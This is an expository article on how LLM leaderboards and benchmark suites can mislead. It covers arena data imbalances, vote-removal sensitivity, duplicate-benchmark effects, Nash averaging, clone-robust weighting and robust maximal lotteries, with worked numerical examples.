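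Each extra entry also brings in more user prompts. OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the arena's data, while 83 open-weight models shared 30%. To estimate what the data are worth, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on mixtures containing different amounts of arena data. They measured its win rate against Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of difficult arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge:

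| Arena data in the mixture | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The large gain has been interpreted as overfitting to the arena, but some of it could come from learning what users want. A multiple-choice exam like MMLU is a poor test of whether the model also became better at ordinary conversation.

### How few votes decide first place

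In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change which model ranks first. Their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes, and refits the scores to check whether the order reverses. Every reversal it reports is therefore real, but it may miss others.

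| Data | Results removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

The two votes on Chatbot Arena were losses by a preview version of GPT-4 to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets are unusually influential because a Bradley–Terry fit makes each model's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Removing a loss to an equal opponent lowers the predicted number by 0.5, while removing a loss to an opponent the model should beat 95% of the time lowers it by 0.95.

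The researchers chose the two votes that mattered most, so two random votes wouldn't necessarily change the leader. Still, the result means that the top two models, both previews of GPT-4, were practically tied. The researchers suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses expert judges and carefully designed questions. It also compares only six models, which probably leaves wider gaps between them.

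Dishonest votes can have a similar effect. Huang and colleagues cite work by Rui Min and colleagues in which a few hundred manipulated votes, on a site with 1.7 million, significantly changed the top of the ranking. They also cite evidence that attackers can often tell which model wrote an anonymous answer. Logins, limits on how often one person can vote, and checks for suspicious patterns make manipulation harder, but they do less about careless voters. In another study cited by Huang and colleagues, replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

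### When tasks are the voters

A benchmark suite can produce a ranking without any human votes. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, treat each task as a voter that ranks the models by their scores. Suppose three models get these scores:

| Model | Coding | Maths | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70 | 50 | 61 |
| Y | 65 | 90 | 60 |
| Z | 60 | 70 | 62 |

Model X beats model Y on coding and writing, Y beats model Z on coding and maths, and Z beats X on maths and writing. Majority voting across the three tasks therefore produces a cycle.

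Averaging the scores puts Y first with 71.7, ahead of Z with 64.0 and X with 60.3. But averaging assumes that a point in maths is worth the same as a point in writing. Y leads because maths scores range over 40 points and writing scores over 2. Rescaling each task's scores to run from 0 to 1 gives all three models an average of 0.5.

As with annotators' utilities, rescaling makes the result depend on which other models are being compared. Suppose a fourth model does no better than the worst of the three on any task. If it scores only 20 on coding and ties for last on the other two tasks, Z moves into first place. If its low score is instead 10 in maths, X leads, and if it is 20 in writing, Y leads.

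A weak fourth model could not change the order of X, Y and Z if every task ranked them the same way, but such a suite would give little more information about their order than a single task. Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt described this trade-off between diversity and stability in a 2024 paper. A suite whose tasks disagree measures more, but irrelevant changes can more easily alter its ranking.

Duplicate tasks cause another problem. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected scores that developers had published for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. Only 10% of the possible scores existed. To compare easy and hard benchmarks, they fitted a curve to each one that predicts how well a model of a given ability should score. They then added four exact copies of one benchmark and recalculated the ranking, repeating this for eight different benchmarks:

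| Method | Average change in rank |
|---|---|
| Average of standardised scores | 5.9 places |
| Fitted curves, equal weights | 1.9 places |
| Fitted curves, less weight for similar benchmarks | 0.6 places |

The weights in the last row come from a language model's measure of how similar the benchmarks' descriptions are. Five identical listings each get a fifth of the weight. This weighting reduced the average change, though one model still moved 44 places.

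Missing scores can reverse the benefit of weighting. If a model has a score for the original benchmark but not for the copies, that score gets a fifth of its intended weight. When only a quarter of the models with the original score also had the copies, the weighted ranking moved by 0.76 places, compared with 0.68 for the unweighted ranking. Calculating each model's weights from only the benchmarks it had scores for reduced the change to 0.15 places.

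The weights make the ranking more stable but not clearly more accurate, since they made almost no difference to how well it predicted results on held-out benchmarks. Using the full pool instead of ten selected benchmarks improved the predictions more, raising the correlation from 0.80 to 0.84 in one test.

### Weights that ignore copies

Nash averaging, which David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2018, finds task weights by solving a game. One player picks a model to get a high score, and the other picks a task to keep the score low. Each task's weight is the probability that the second player picks it at equilibrium. If several equilibria exist, the method uses the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly.

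Nash averaging gives each task a third of the weight for the rescaled scores of X, Y and Z, and the models tie. If the suite lists coding twice, an ordinary average puts X first with 0.63, ahead of Y with 0.50 and Z with 0.38. Nash averaging splits coding's third between the two listings, so the models still tie.

The method needs scores on a comparable scale. Without some adjustment for difficulty, a broken task on which every model scores zero would get all the weight. Berriaud and Wattenhofer also object that such guarantees cover exact copies but can fail if a copy differs even slightly.

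One proposal bases weights on the distance between tasks. Every task gets some weight, similar tasks get similar weights, and adding a near-copy barely changes the weights of distant tasks. These conditions conflict with another natural one, that a group of near-copies together keep the weight of one task. Suppose a suite has one writing task and three almost identical maths tasks. The extra condition would give each subject half the weight. If two of the maths tasks are much closer to each other than to the third, they get an eighth each and the third gets a quarter. If all three are equally far apart, they get a sixth each. A tiny change to the tasks can turn one arrangement into the other, so it would make their weights jump.

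*Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) extends the approach to any measure of distance. One version links tasks within a distance r of each other. Tasks with exactly the same links form a class, and each class gets an equal share of the weight. The method then averages the weights over a range of values for r. Suppose two maths tasks are 0.1 apart, a writing task is 1 away from both, and r ranges evenly from 0 to 0.5. The maths tasks get about 27% each and the writing task gets about 47%.

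In Lin and Lin's tests, a rule from this paper gave the most stable ranking with complete copies. Someone still has to choose the distance, and two tasks with similar descriptions may measure different abilities.

### A set of winners

A maximal lottery can handle a cycle among models as it does a cycle among responses. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* that adding versions of a model doesn't change the other models' probabilities, as long as no added version does better than the original against any opponent. But they find that the lottery can favour a model that does badly with some groups of users.

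Suppose English speakers prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3, each by 80% to 20%. Spanish speakers prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 3 to model 1, by the same margins. If English speakers are a majority, the ordinary lottery always picks model 1, which wins only 20% of the time against model 3 among Spanish speakers.

Khalaf and colleagues' robust lottery maximises the lowest win rate across a chosen range of populations. If the range includes each group on its own, the lottery picks model 1 two-thirds of the time and model 2 one-third. It wins against any opponent at least 40% of the time in either group.

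A developer can choose a narrower range that covers only sampling error. With K groups and n votes, the researchers let a share √(K/n) + √(2 ln(2/δ)/n) of the population shift between groups, where δ is the accepted chance of error. For four groups, 10,000 votes and a 5% chance of error, that share is about 5%.

They tested the method on LMArena votes, grouped by the language of the prompt. In the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, two randomly drawn groups preferred different models 42% to 47% of the time. The ordinary lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most cautious robust lottery spread its probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. On held-out votes, this robust lottery raised the win rate in the worst-served groups and slightly lowered it in the best-served ones. As with other methods that protect the worst-off group,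 a group with few votes could have a large effect on the result.

### Questions to ask about a ranking

A reader can judge a published ranking better with answers to these questions:

- **How many models did each developer enter, and are all the scores public?** Singh and colleagues want arenas to ban the withdrawal of scores and suggest a limit of three private versions at a time.
- **How does the site choose opponents and retire models?** They recommend collecting more votes on the pairs whose results are most uncertain, instead of favouring well-known developers.
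- **How many votes would change the leader?** On about 50,000 votes, Huang and colleagues' check takes under three minutes on a personal computer.
- **Does the leader change with the language or type of prompt?** If so, a user should look at the results for their own kind of work.
- **For a benchmark suite, which scores are missing, and does listing one task twice change the order?** Developers may be less likely to report benchmarks on which their models did badly.

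The obvious objection to replacing a ranking with a lottery or a table of results is that users want a single ordered list. A set of four models is little help to a company that can license only one. Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't directly provide a leaderboard, and point to work by Marc Lanctot and colleagues that extends maximal lotteries to produce a ranking.

A simple way to make a list is to put every model the lottery might pick in the top tier, remove those models and repeat. In the benchmark example, X, Y and Z would share the top tier, and the weak fourth model would come below them. This gives users an order without inventing one among models whose results form a cycle. It won't find every practical tie, because a model that beats its closest rival with 50.1% support would still be alone in the top tier. A site should therefore also group models whose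 order depends on a handful of votes. A company choosing within a tier can decide on price or test the models on its own prompts.
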